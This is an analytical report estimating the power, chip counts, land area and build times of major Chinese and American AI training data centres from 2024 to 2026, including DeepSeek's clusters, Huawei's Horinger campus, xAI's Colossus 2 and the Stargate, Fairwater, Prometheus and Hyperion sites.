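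## Chinese clusters from DeepSeek-V3 to Huawei's Horinger site, 2024 to 2026

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, trained DeepSeek-V3 on a cluster that needed about 3.3 MW of facility power. The model was released in December 2024, and two months later Colossus 1 needed about a hundred times as much. China also has much larger sites. Epoch AI has used satellite images to track three with between 169 and 221 MW of IT power. Chinese models can rarely be matched to Chinese sites, because developers describe training runs without giving locations and satellite images don't show what the computers inside a building are doing.

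### DeepSeek-V3's cluster

DeepSeek gives the size of the cluster in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) as 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China after the US restricted chip exports in October 2022. It has slower links between chips but the same TDP of 700 W. The usual formula, with the 2024 PUE of 1.12, gives:

> chip power: 2,048 × 700 W = 1.43 MW
>
> IT power: 1.43 MW × 2.03 = 2.91 MW
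>
> facility power: 2.91 MW × 1.12 = 3.26 MW

Epoch AI's method with a peak PUE of 1.4 would raise the last figure to 4.2 MW. At eight chips to a server and four servers to a rack, the cluster would fill 64 racks, or part of one hall in an ordinary data centre. Its location, site area and cooling are unknown, as is whether the building was new. The public knows about the cluster only because DeepSeek described it.

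DeepSeek-V3's training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, or 57 days on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek didn't publish the number of floating-point operations (FLOP). *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates 2.9 × 10^24 from a general model of training costs. A common rule of thumb, six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text, gives 3.3 × 10^24. Only active parameters count because DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

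| | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4 (estimated) | Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 2,048 H800s | 25,000 A100s | 16,384 H100s |
| Duration | 57 days | 90 to 100 days | at least 78 days |
| FLOP | about 3 × 10^24 | 2.15 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| Facility power | 3.3 MW | 24 MW | 26 MW |

DeepSeek-V3 used about a seventh of the compute estimated for GPT-4 and a thirteenth of Llama 3 405B's. In DeepSeek's own evaluations, it beat every other open model on general knowledge tests and was roughly level with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading closed models of 2024. It trailed both on English factual questions and was slightly behind Claude on software engineering. If these results are even roughly right, a facility that needed about a seventh of the power of the GPT-4 cluster produced a stronger model than GPT-4 less than two years after GPT-4's release.

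### The dispute over 2,048 chips

The technical report puts the cost of the run at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour and excluding earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek's later paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), contrasts the run's "just 2,048" GPUs with the clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands that Google, Meta, xAI and others had built. That comparison is unfair because it sets the chips used in one run against a rival's entire cluster. The comparable figure for Meta is the 16,384 H100s that trained Llama 3 405B, eight times as many.

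*The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that a final run may take a fifth or less of the compute a laboratory spends developing a model. At a fifth, DeepSeek-V3 would have needed 13.9 million GPU-hours in total. The same 2,048 chips could have supplied that in 284 days, or about 5,800 chips drawing 9.2 MW could have done so in 100 days. The excluded experiments therefore don't prove that DeepSeek had a much larger cluster, though it probably ran other models and served users at the same time. The number of other chips it had in 2024 is unknown.

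*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* predicts 2.5 million GPU-hours from the model's design and the amount of training text, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. So 2,048 chips is a credible figure for the final run and the right one for estimating how large a facility a run needs, but it is a poor guide to how much hardware a company needs to compete with DeepSeek.

Similar confusion followed in 2025, when DeepSeek reported spending $294,000 to train its reasoning model R1, mostly on H800s, according to CNews' *Невзирая на санкции и запреты* (2026). At $2 per GPU-hour, that would pay for three days on the V3 cluster, so the figure can only cover the extra training that turned V3 into R1.

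### The hardware behind DeepSeek's 2026 models

DeepSeek has disclosed much less about V4, which it released as a preview on 24 April 2026. It said it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend accelerators. Reuters later reported that DeepSeek had used Ascend chips for some of the training, but Huawei didn't specify the stage in its statement. Hugging Face found no mention of training on Ascend in DeepSeek's model cards or technical reports.

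In February 2026 a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, probably at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. US rules bar these chips, the generation after the H100, from China. The official wouldn't say how the government knew, according to Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*.

In November, Unemployment Labs published technical evidence in *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Training starts from random weights, and faint traces of them survive in the finished model. Unemployment Labs searched for the hardware and settings that would reproduce these traces. DeepSeek's 2026 models matched Blackwell, and its earlier ones matched the H100 generation. The researchers repeated the match for one version, V4-Flash, on real Blackwell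 chips. This is better evidence than an official's unsupported statement, but it shows only which hardware DeepSeek used to create the starting weights. DeepSeek could in principle have trained the models on other machines.

In a leaked transcript of a July 2026 investor Q&A, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said that the company had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 of NVIDIA's. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham calculate that such a fleet would draw about 23 MW, probably as IT power. They conclude that it could serve DeepSeek's users and do much of the later training, but that there is no proof it pretrained V4. Without a chip count for V4's pretraining, nobody outside DeepSeek can calculate the power that run used. Liang also told investors that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of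 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

### Larger documented runs

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, published details of a run with six times as many chips as DeepSeek-V3's in *MegaScale* (2024), a paper with Peking University. It trained a model of 175 billion parameters on 12,288 GPUs, and 55.2% of the chips' theoretical speed went into the model's calculations. That is 1.34 times the rate of Megatron-LM, a widely used training program. The chips were most likely of the A100 generation, since the H800 was still new in 2023. With the 2023 PUE of 1.14, the power would be:

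| If the GPUs were | Chip power | IT power | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100s (400 W) | 4.9 MW | 10.0 MW | 11.4 MW |
| H800s (700 W) | 8.6 MW | 17.5 MW | 19.9 MW |

ByteDance's 12,288 A100s, running at 55.2% of their peak speed, could complete a run of GPT-4's estimated size in about 118 days, not counting breakdowns. A developer could therefore have matched GPT-4's compute with about half the power by training for a few more weeks. The cluster's location, area and cooling are unknown, and so is whether ByteDance built a new facility for it.

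Meituan, a food delivery company, claims a much larger run, in which it trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham find this technically plausible and estimate that the run took 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP over about 33 days, with chips similar to Huawei's Ascend 910B. Meituan hasn't published the run's duration, and outsiders can't verify the claim.

If each chip drew 400 W, like an A100, the facility would need about 45 MW at the 2025 PUE of 1.10. That is around 14 times the power of the DeepSeek-V3 cluster, for three times the compute in a little over half the time. The comparison is rough because the 33-day estimate depends on an assumed utilisation of 30% and a guess about time lost to failures. Even so, a run on Chinese chips probably needs a considerably larger facility than the same run on NVIDIA chips.

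### Alibaba's Zhangbei

Zhangbei is a county in Hebei province, northwest of Beijing, with plentiful wind and solar power. Alibaba opened a large data centre there in 2016, according to sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers*. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* covers a newer group of six buildings. Satellite images show groundwork in May 2024, and by 17 September 2025 a large substation was connected to transmission lines and three buildings had all their chillers. Epoch AI estimates 85 MW of IT power in September 2025 and 169 MW from January 2026, when it expected the other three buildings to be ready. At 169 MW, the facility would draw 203 MW with a peak PUE of 1.2, or 237 MW with a peak PUE of 1.4.

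The chillers were also the best sign of which buildings were running. In an image from 23 December 2025, some chillers on two of the newer buildings had snow in their fan openings, which warm air from a working chiller would have melted. The chillers are probably air-cooled, although Epoch AI lists the site's cooling as unknown. The site's area is also unknown.

Epoch AI estimates that the site uses NVIDIA H20s, a slower chip designed to comply with US export rules, and that together they can perform 6.31 × 10^19 8-bit operations per second. An H20 performs 296 trillion of these per second, so the site would hold about 213,000. At 400 W each, multiplied by 2.03, that many chips would need 173 MW of IT power, close to Epoch AI's 169 MW. This is weak confirmation, because Epoch AI estimated the power from the cooling equipment and then the number of chips from the power.

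The type of chip is much less certain than the power. In June 2026 Epoch AI listed 130,000 H100-equivalents for the same site, four times the 32,000 in its newer record. At 169 MW, the older figure implies 1,300 W per H100-equivalent, about what H100s or H800s need, while the newer one implies 5,300 W, which fits H20s. Epoch AI probably changed its assumption about the chips, not the buildings. If so, the images support roughly 170 MW but leave the site's computing capacity uncertain by a factor of four.

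### Huawei's Horinger

Huawei announced a campus in Horinger, a new district near Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia. Land clearing followed an official ceremony on 8 October 2023, so the site was easy to notice before it had any buildings. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reconstructs its growth.

| Date | Buildings operating | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
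| May 2026 | 2 | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| August 2026 | 3 | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (expected) | 4 | 216 MW | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (expected) | 5 | 351 MW | 141,000 |

The first building took 20 months from land clearing to operation, compared with about four months for xAI's refit of the Memphis factory. The three buildings operating in August 2026 would need 204 to 238 MW of facility power at peak PUEs of 1.2 to 1.4. The site's area is unknown.

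Epoch AI counted and measured the cooling equipment in satellite images, calculated how much heat the equipment could remove, and used that to estimate the site's power. It then used Huawei's sales to estimate the number of chips at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish account of the analysis.

Xataka also gives 286 MW for the four buildings, well above the 216 MW in the table. The difference is probably due to empty racks, because Epoch AI multiplies capacity by the occupancy rate that officials report for the district, about 76%, and 76% of 286 is 217. Epoch AI compared its estimate with the substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW). The 286, 304 and 230 MW figures are of the same order, but taking any of them as the power in use would have overestimated it, as with the first building at Project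 Osmium.

The site uses cooling towers, and Epoch AI judged that they were running because satellite images show clouds of condensed vapour and coloured smears on the fans. The smears appear because a satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment, while the fans are turning. ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026) reports officials' statements that the district's data centres cool with reclaimed water and that the average temperature of 6.7°C keeps cooling costs down. At the US average of 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, 170 MW running all year would use 2.7 million cubic metres of water. All the data centres in Ulanqab, another computing hub in the region, used 1.54 million in 2025. The US average therefore probably overstates Horinger's use, although Ulanqab's total may also be low because its sites were far from full.

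In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put Horinger's computing capacity at 7% of that of Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis site and then the largest in the world. Horinger has 18% of the 946 MW of IT power that Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists for the xAI site, so it needs about 2.5 times as much power for the same computation. SemiAnalysis found the same ratio when it compared Huawei's CloudMatrix system of 384 Ascend chips with NVIDIA's GB200 system.

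Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, took about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to pretrain, slightly more than GPT-4. Pretraining it in 90 days would take about 27,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips. Epoch AI's projection for the next Horinger building implies roughly 1,780 W of IT power per 950DT, so the run would need 48 MW, more than twice the 20 MW estimated for the GPT-4 cluster. The chip count and the power per chip are both forecasts for hardware that had barely started to ship.

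Epoch AI doesn't say which models, if any, developers have trained at Horinger. Huawei owns the chips, and officials told ABC Color that more than 80% of the district's computing capacity serves Beijing, about 400 km away.

ABC Color reports an official total of about 146,000 petaflops (1.46 × 10^20 operations per second) of AI capacity for the district, which has 62 data centre projects, but doesn't give the number format. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's campus alone has 1.60 × 10^20 in 8-bit arithmetic. If the official total is also 8-bit, Epoch AI's estimate for the campus is higher than the total for the district, so at least one of the figures is wrong or out of date. If the total is 16-bit, which seems more likely, Huawei has a little over half of the district's capacity.

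### Why less is known about Chinese sites

Epoch AI has covered a larger Chinese site than either of these. Its *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* lists 221 MW of IT power and 123,000 H100-equivalents at a campus that began operating in July 2025. VNET, the data centre company that runs the campus, has said the site handles training-related work. Epoch AI names ByteDance as the user but marks this as speculative. Zhangbei was the only Chinese site in Epoch AI's June 2026 table of data centres.

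Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset covers 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. This is a global figure, so it doesn't show that Chinese coverage is worse, but with so little covered, a small bias could matter a lot. China accounts for 15% of the performance in the dataset. If the dataset covered Chinese capacity at half the rate it covered capacity elsewhere, China's true share would be about 26%. Pilz and colleagues believe the overall distribution is broadly representative. They think Chinese owners may have become more secretive, but that this hasn't affected the dataset's coverage.

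The sources behind the estimates are also thinner. For Colossus 1, Epoch AI could use regulatory filings as well as images and company statements. It lists no regulatory filings among the main inputs for the three Chinese sites, and for Zhangbei it lists no company disclosures either. Export controls give Chinese developers another reason for secrecy, since disclosing Blackwell chips could reveal a violation. Some of what they disclose appears only in Chinese-language announcements. Poor disclosure is not limited to China, as Hugging Face found no sign of the hardware used for at least 40% of top models worldwide.

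DeepSeek advertised for a data centre engineer in Ulanqab, which analysts took as a hint of a new site, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). Bloomberg then reported plans for a gigawatt of capacity there, and later for at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a DeepSeek site in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode (2026). At 1,780 W each, 160,000 of these chips would need about 280 MW of IT power. DeepSeek reportedly intends to use them to answer users' queries and has no current plans to train on them.

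Envision, a wind turbine maker, announced in August 2026 that its Galaxy campus in Ulanqab had opened. It gave the area as 120,000 square metres but didn't make clear whether that is land or floor space. SemiAnalysis's researchers visited in September and reported 120 MW built and 800 MW of IT power planned by the end of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*. The campus is for two internet companies, which the researchers didn't name.

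## Colossus 2 and the gigawatt campuses, 2025 to 2026

In late November 2026, five American campuses each had about three to six times the 221 MW of IT power at the largest Chinese site described above. Epoch AI ranked xAI's second Memphis site, Colossus 2, first with 1,246 MW, more than three and a half times its figure for Colossus 1.

The facility power in the table uses Epoch AI's default peak PUEs, 1.2 for Amazon, Microsoft and Meta and 1.4 for the others.

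| Site | Main user | IT power | Facility power | H100-equivalents | Planned IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | xAI, Anthropic | 1,246 MW | 1,744 MW | 1,475,000 | 1,531 MW (2027) |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 1,244 MW | 818,000 | 1,925 MW (2028) |
| Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,154 MW | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 811 MW | 770,000 | 1,022 MW (2028) |
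| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft, OpenAI | 636 MW | 763 MW | 769,000 | unknown |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft, OpenAI (likely) | 369 MW | 443 MW | 446,000 | 2,263 MW (2028) |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,632 MW (2028) |

### Colossus 2 in SpaceX's filing

Colossus 2 is the best documented of these sites because its owner, SpaceX, published chip counts and power together in its S-1 filing. The filing lists about 110,000 GB200 processors and about 210 MW of "compute power" for the first cluster, and 110,000 GB300s, a slightly newer chip, and 220 MW for the second. The next phase adds at least 220,000 GB300s and over 400 MW.

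Epoch AI takes "compute power" to mean server power. Multiplying by 1.14 for the switches, storage and other equipment gives the IT power.

| Date | Chips, total | "Compute power", total | IT power | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 110,000 | 210 MW | 239 MW | 335 MW |
| April 2026 | 220,000 | 430 MW | 490 MW | 686 MW |
| June 2026 | 440,000 | 830 MW | 946 MW | 1,324 MW |

The filing doesn't define the term, and the choice of definition changes the result by 14%. At 120 kW for a rack of 72 chips, 110,000 GB200s would need 183 MW of server power and 209 MW of IT power, so the 210 MW could include the switches and storage. But Meta's 72-chip systems draw about 140 kW, and at that rate the servers alone would need 214 MW, which supports Epoch AI's reading. Two of Epoch AI's other checks fall between the two readings, with enough cooling equipment in June 2026 to support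 about 850 MW of IT power and enough generators for about 900 MW. The true figure for that month was probably between 830 and 946 MW.

The word "processors" is also ambiguous, since NVIDIA uses the name GB200 for a module with two GPUs. Here it must mean individual GPUs, because 210 MW divided by 110,000 is about 1,900 W each, a plausible share of a server's power for one GPU but too little for two.

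In August 2026, Epoch AI expected the next increase in February 2027, when xAI would finish a third building and bring the site to 1,531 MW. By late November, Epoch AI had raised its estimate of the site's current power to 1,246 MW, which includes about half of that increase. If the additional chips are also GB300s, the site now has around 580,000 chips. Cleanview had counted roughly 550,000 in the spring, more than the S-1 supports for that date.

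In January 2026 Colossus 2 had cooling for only about 350 MW, although Musk claimed 1 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI estimated that the site's IT equipment was using 239 MW at the time.

### Turbines in Mississippi

Colossus 2 had no utility power in May 2026. A year earlier, xAI had not yet submitted a final request for grid power, and the Memphis utility was studying options from 260 MW to 1.1 GW. The site has only a small gas line, so xAI couldn't easily put large generators beside the computers.

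xAI bought a former Duke Energy power plant site just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and installed gas turbines there. Medium-voltage lines carry the electricity to the data centre. Epoch AI suggests that xAI may have chosen Mississippi to get faster approval.

| Date | Turbines at Southaven | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 18 | unknown |
| Late 2025 | 27 | 495 MW |
| Mid-May 2026 | about 59 | about 1,300 MW |

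All 59 turbines were temporary, according to Cleanview. In March 2026 the state regulator issued an air permit for 41 permanent generators with about 1.2 GW of capacity, but by mid-May xAI had installed none of them. The regulator allows trailer-mounted turbines to run without a permit for up to a year. The Southern Environmental Law Center disputes this, as it did in Memphis, and sued in April 2026 with the NAACP and the environmental law group Earthjustice. When the NAACP asked a court to shut the turbines down, xAI replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them.

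The turbines' 1.3 GW is about equal to the 1,324 MW peak facility power estimated for June, which leaves no spare capacity for breakdowns. Epoch AI says data centres typically draw 60% to 80% of capacity on average, or about 790 to 1,060 MW here, so the turbines could have run the site on most days. The November figure of 1,246 MW of IT power implies a peak of about 1.74 GW at 40% overhead. Either xAI has added several hundred megawatts of supply since May, or the site's overhead is well below 40%. Cleanview reports that xAI has ordered five much larger turbines totalling 1.9 GW.

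The batteries beside the building were connected by September 2025. Their capacity is unknown. As at Colossus 1, they probably absorb swings in the training load, which matters more at a site that cannot rely on the grid.

### Buildings and cooling at Colossus 2

xAI again started with an existing building, a warehouse of about 1 million square feet from 2023. It later took over a second warehouse of about 810,000 square feet in Southaven. With Colossus 1, the three buildings have about 2.6 million square feet of floor space, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. The third building that Epoch AI saw under construction in June 2026, with half a roof, is new.

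Nobody has published a measured land area for the whole site. The two plots that xAI bought with the first warehouse cover 100 acres (0.4 square kilometres), but that excludes the power plant and the other Mississippi properties.

The first cooling equipment was a row of air-cooled chillers. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* counted 119 on 22 August 2025 and Epoch AI counted 121 on 8 September, enough for about 200 MW. From the following winter, xAI added arrays of large air-cooled condensers, which evaporate no water. At about the same time, it was replacing chillers with cooling towers at Colossus 1. Dry cooling uses more electricity on hot days, and xAI was generating its own electricity at Colossus 2.

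Cooling may also limit the next expansion. Epoch AI calculates that finishing the current arrays and adding three more would bring the total to about 1,390 MW. Reaching 1.5 GW of IT power would take mobile coolers as well.

### Why New Carlisle led by power

Amazon built the New Carlisle campus for Anthropic as part of Project Rainier. In early November 2026 it still had more IT power than Colossus 2, at 1,037 MW against 946 MW, according to Epoch AI's ranking at the time. Colossus 2 already had more computing capacity, at 1,112,000 H100-equivalents against 818,000.

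This is because New Carlisle uses Trainium2, an accelerator that Amazon designed. In October 2025, the head of Amazon's cloud business said about 500,000 of them were running in Indiana. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts the campus at 398 MW and 300,000 H100-equivalents at that point, and the other figures are derived from these.

| | Trainium2 at New Carlisle | GB200 and GB300 at Colossus 2 |
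|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents per chip | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| IT power per chip | about 800 W | about 2,150 W |
| IT power per H100-equivalent, early November 2026 | 1,270 W | 850 W |

A Trainium2 needs a little over a third of the power of a GB200 but runs at less than a quarter of the speed. With NVIDIA's chips, New Carlisle's 1,037 MW would have supported about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Both comparisons use peak speeds, so the gap on a real training run could be larger or smaller.

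Even the lead in power depended on the measure. At Epoch AI's default peak PUEs, facility power in early November was 1,244 MW at New Carlisle and 1,324 MW at Colossus 2. Epoch AI's error range was too wide to tell which of two sites was larger from a 10% difference. By the end of the month, Epoch AI's new estimate for Colossus 2 put it ahead on every measure.

New Carlisle is entirely new construction. Amazon began clearing land in February 2024 and has added buildings in batches.

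| Date | Buildings operating | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 7 | 398 MW |
| December 2025 | 11 | 626 MW |
| March 2026 | 16 | 910 MW |
| October 2026 | 18 | 1,037 MW |

Each of the first 16 buildings therefore has about 57 MW of IT power, enough for more than two GPT-4 clusters. Based on an air quality permit from May 2026, Epoch AI estimates that another 14 buildings will bring the total to 1,925 MW in 2028.

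Amazon cools the buildings directly with outside air, so the campus has no chillers or cooling towers. Epoch AI mentions only backup generators, so the main power supply presumably comes from the grid. Epoch AI has measured the land area of three sites, but not this one.

### Abilene

Abilene is the first site of Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme. The developer Crusoe built the campus, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's 206 MW figure, cited earlier, dates from when only two of the eight buildings were running.

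Each building has 103 MW of IT power and about 50,000 NVIDIA Blackwell chips. Crusoe disclosed the chip count, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. The whole campus has about 400,000 chips and 824 MW of IT power.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the buildings as follows:

- Building 1 was fully running by late September 2025, and building 2 by December.
- Buildings 3 and 4 followed in May 2026, about a month after Oracle posted that only 200 MW was in operation.
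- Oracle told investors on 10 September 2026 that it had delivered six buildings.
- The date for the last two, 1 November, is Epoch AI's extrapolation, since Oracle gave none.

Abilene's 824 MW is therefore a little less certain than the rest of its record. If the last two buildings were late, the site had 618 MW and ranked below Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta.

The site gets its power from the grid and from on-site gas turbines. A 200 MW substation dates from 2022, two years before work started on the data centre, and its owner enlarged it in 2024. Five turbines were in place in September 2025, with five more under construction. A 1 GW substation looked complete by July 2026. Air-cooled chillers provide the cooling.

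Planned sizes can also shrink. OpenAI intended to expand the Abilene campus to 2.1 GW but has since directed that capacity to other locations. Microsoft has taken on a neighbouring 900 MW site with Crusoe. The two sites might look like one campus from above, although they have different users.

### Microsoft's Fairwater sites

Fairwater is Microsoft's name for an AI data centre design, with one site in Wisconsin and another near Atlanta. The Atlanta site is the larger so far, at 636 MW. Epoch AI estimates that it started operating in October 2025 with about 370,000 H100-equivalents, making it the largest AI data centre in the world for two months. Microsoft disclosed the site on 12 November 2025, according to Lockwood, who places it west of Fayetteville, Georgia, on a 230-kilovolt transmission line whose nearest power stations burn coal and gas. Its area is unknown.

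The Wisconsin site, in Mount Pleasant, has one building in operation. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* puts its power at 369 MW, more than all of Colossus 1, and dates its opening to 16 April 2026, based on a Microsoft post. The chips are probably NVIDIA B200s. A second building of the same size should open in early 2027.

After that, Microsoft plans nine more buildings, which would take the site to 2,263 MW in 2028, the largest total in Epoch AI's data. This is the least certain of the projections. Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (November 2025) projected 3.3 GW by late 2027 for an earlier design with four buildings. At a peak PUE of 1.2, the new plan comes to 2.7 GW of facility power. The 2028 date assumes that the nine buildings take an average of two years to build from the ground preparation that Epoch AI saw in May 2026.

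The Wisconsin campus covers 315 acres (1.3 square kilometres) and uses closed-loop liquid cooling, according to Data Center Map's *Microsoft Fairwater 1 Campus*. The same water circulates between the chips and the cooling plant, so the site needs little new water. The power comes from the grid. The regional operator, MISO, was planning for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load in Mount Pleasant, well above the 884 MW that the first two buildings should need.

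### Meta's Prometheus and Hyperion

Meta assembled Prometheus from the space it could get in and around New Albany, Ohio. The cluster occupies Meta's own data centres, buildings owned by other companies, and long tents of waterproof fabric over aluminium frames, all joined by a dedicated network. Its chips are GB200s and GB300s, probably mostly GB300s.

Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* puts the power of Meta's Prometheus campus at 76 MW in October 2025, 368 MW in January 2026 and 471 MW at the end of August. The 676 MW in the first table includes eight tents that Epoch AI expected to start up by 30 November, when two gas plants were due to be complete. Each tent has about 26 MW of IT power, roughly as much as the Llama 3 training run used.

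The pipeline company Williams owns the two gas plants, Socrates South and Socrates North, which can deliver 400 MW between them. Socrates South supplies Meta directly, with no connection to the regional grid. Its 30 engines and turbines are rated at 307.5 MW in total, according to Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*. At 95°F (35°C) they would produce only 258 MW, because turbines lose power in hot air, and Williams guarantees 200 MW with two units in reserve. xAI has evidently accepted more risk at Southaven, where the same margin would leave about 845 MW of dependable power from 1.3 GW of turbines.

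Meta also gets up to 250 MW through a substation that the local utility built for an Intel chip factory. Intel postponed the factory, and Meta can use the substation until the end of 2028. A large new substation near a data centre may therefore have been built for another purpose.

Halls designed for AI have water pipes for liquid cooling, while older halls rely on the extra cooling racks that Meta used for its first Blackwell chips.

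The campus on Beech Road where Prometheus began covers 740 acres (3.0 square kilometres). Dividing Prometheus's power by this area would give a misleading density, because the campus includes five conventional data centres and a tent that Epoch AI doesn't count as part of Prometheus, and excludes Prometheus buildings elsewhere in the business park. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI removed the five conventional buildings in April 2026, after an industry expert said they were not the ones that Meta had filled with 129,000 H100s. The Llama 4 cluster was therefore probably not in New Albany, but its location remains unknown.

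Meta announced Hyperion, its next campus, in December 2024 and began clearing land in Holly Ridge, Louisiana, the same month. No computers were running there in late November 2026. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects 1,632 MW for the first phase at the start of 2028, which corresponds to the site's 1.8 GW grid request, with 10% for overhead. The utility, Entergy, is building three gas turbines with a total of 2,262 MW, which Epoch AI assumes will mostly serve as backup for the site.

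Meta's final figure for Hyperion is 5 GW. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* says that this is IT capacity, in nearly 10 million square feet of buildings, and that Meta and Entergy have agreed to fund seven new gas plants and three large batteries. Epoch AI wrote in September 2026 that it had seen no concrete evidence of 5 GW at Holly Ridge alone. The announcement is evidence of intent, and Meta has bought more land, but 5 GW is three times the capacity anyone can currently trace to buildings and a grid connection.

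### Land and megawatts

Epoch AI has traced the outlines of Colossus 1, Abilene and Hyperion on satellite images. The table adds Fairwater Wisconsin's 315 acres.

| Site | Land area | IT power | IT power per sq km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 0.39 sq km | 340 MW | 872 MW |
| Fairwater Wisconsin, one building | 1.3 sq km | 369 MW | 289 MW |
| Abilene | 3.5 sq km | 824 MW | 235 MW |
| Hyperion, first phase (planned) | 11 sq km | 1,632 MW | 148 MW |

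Power per square kilometre differs by a factor of six across sites, so land area alone gives a very poor estimate of power. Hyperion has 28 times the land of Colossus 1 and will have about five times its power.

Data centre buildings take up a small part of a campus. Abilene's eight cover 0.36 square kilometres, about 10% of the site, and the rest is substations, turbines, cooling equipment, roads and empty ground. Colossus 1 has much less around its building, and the building holds about twice as much IT power per unit of floor area as Abilene's.

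The area is also nearly fixed from the day that the owner clears the land, while the power grows for years. Abilene had 29 MW per square kilometre in September 2025 and eight times that in November 2026. Owners buy land for later phases, too. Goldman (2026), in *Meta's Hyperion AI data center will sprawl*, reported that Meta had acquired about 1,400 acres (5.7 square kilometres) next to Hyperion, where workers were already preparing the ground. Hyperion's area grew by half or more without a single extra megawatt. (Goldman gives the original site as 2,250 acres, or 9.1 square kilometres. Epoch AI's 11 comes from tracing the cleared land and is about a fifth larger.)

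A site's outline can also omit its power supply. Under Epoch AI's method, the turbines in Mississippi would not count toward the area of Colossus 2. Two sites with the same computers could have very different outlines if only one generates its power on site.

Another Stargate site in Shackelford County, Texas, just over the county line from Abilene, will have 2 GW on 4.9 square kilometres, according to Epoch AI. That would be two to three times the planned power per unit of land at Hyperion, depending on whether the 2 GW includes cooling.

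### How long the sites took to build

Epoch AI measures build times from the first visible clearing of land to the first sign that a building is operating, and then to 1 GW of facility power. Without better evidence, it assumes a building starts up 150 days after its roof is finished, so the dates can be wrong by months. The last two columns use the facility power implied by the default peak PUEs.

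| Site | Land clearing | First operation | Months | 1 GW of facility power | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | February 2025 | October 2025 | 8 | June 2026 | 16 |
| New Carlisle | February 2024 | June 2025 | 16 | March 2026 | 25 |
| Abilene | May 2024 | September 2025 | 16 | November 2026 | 29 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | July 2023 | April 2026 | 33 | May 2028 (expected) | 58 |
| Prometheus | April 2022 | October 2025 | 42 | July 2027 (expected) | 63 |
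| Hyperion | December 2024 | January 2028 (expected) | 36 | January 2028 (expected) | 36 |

Epoch AI (2025) reported in November that gigawatt-scale data centres could take two years or less to build. By the dates used here, only Colossus 2 has been built that quickly so far, though New Carlisle took about a month longer than two years. Three sites had their first computers running within a year and a half.

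Colossus 2 was fast partly because xAI began with a finished warehouse and partly because it didn't wait for grid power. Prometheus looks slow because the project dates back to 2017, but it was a conventional data centre project until Meta redirected it to AI in early 2025, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). The first AI building took less than a year from that decision.

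Power supply now causes delays, as it did for Meta's tents. Their fabric walls saved construction time, which Meta then lost waiting for gas turbines. Workers started clearing land for the northern group in June 2025 and had roofed the first five tents by January 2026. By the end of August the tents looked complete, but they had no electricity because the gas plant wasn't running. If the tents did start operating on 30 November, they took 18 months from the start of land clearing, slightly longer than New Carlisle's first permanent buildings.

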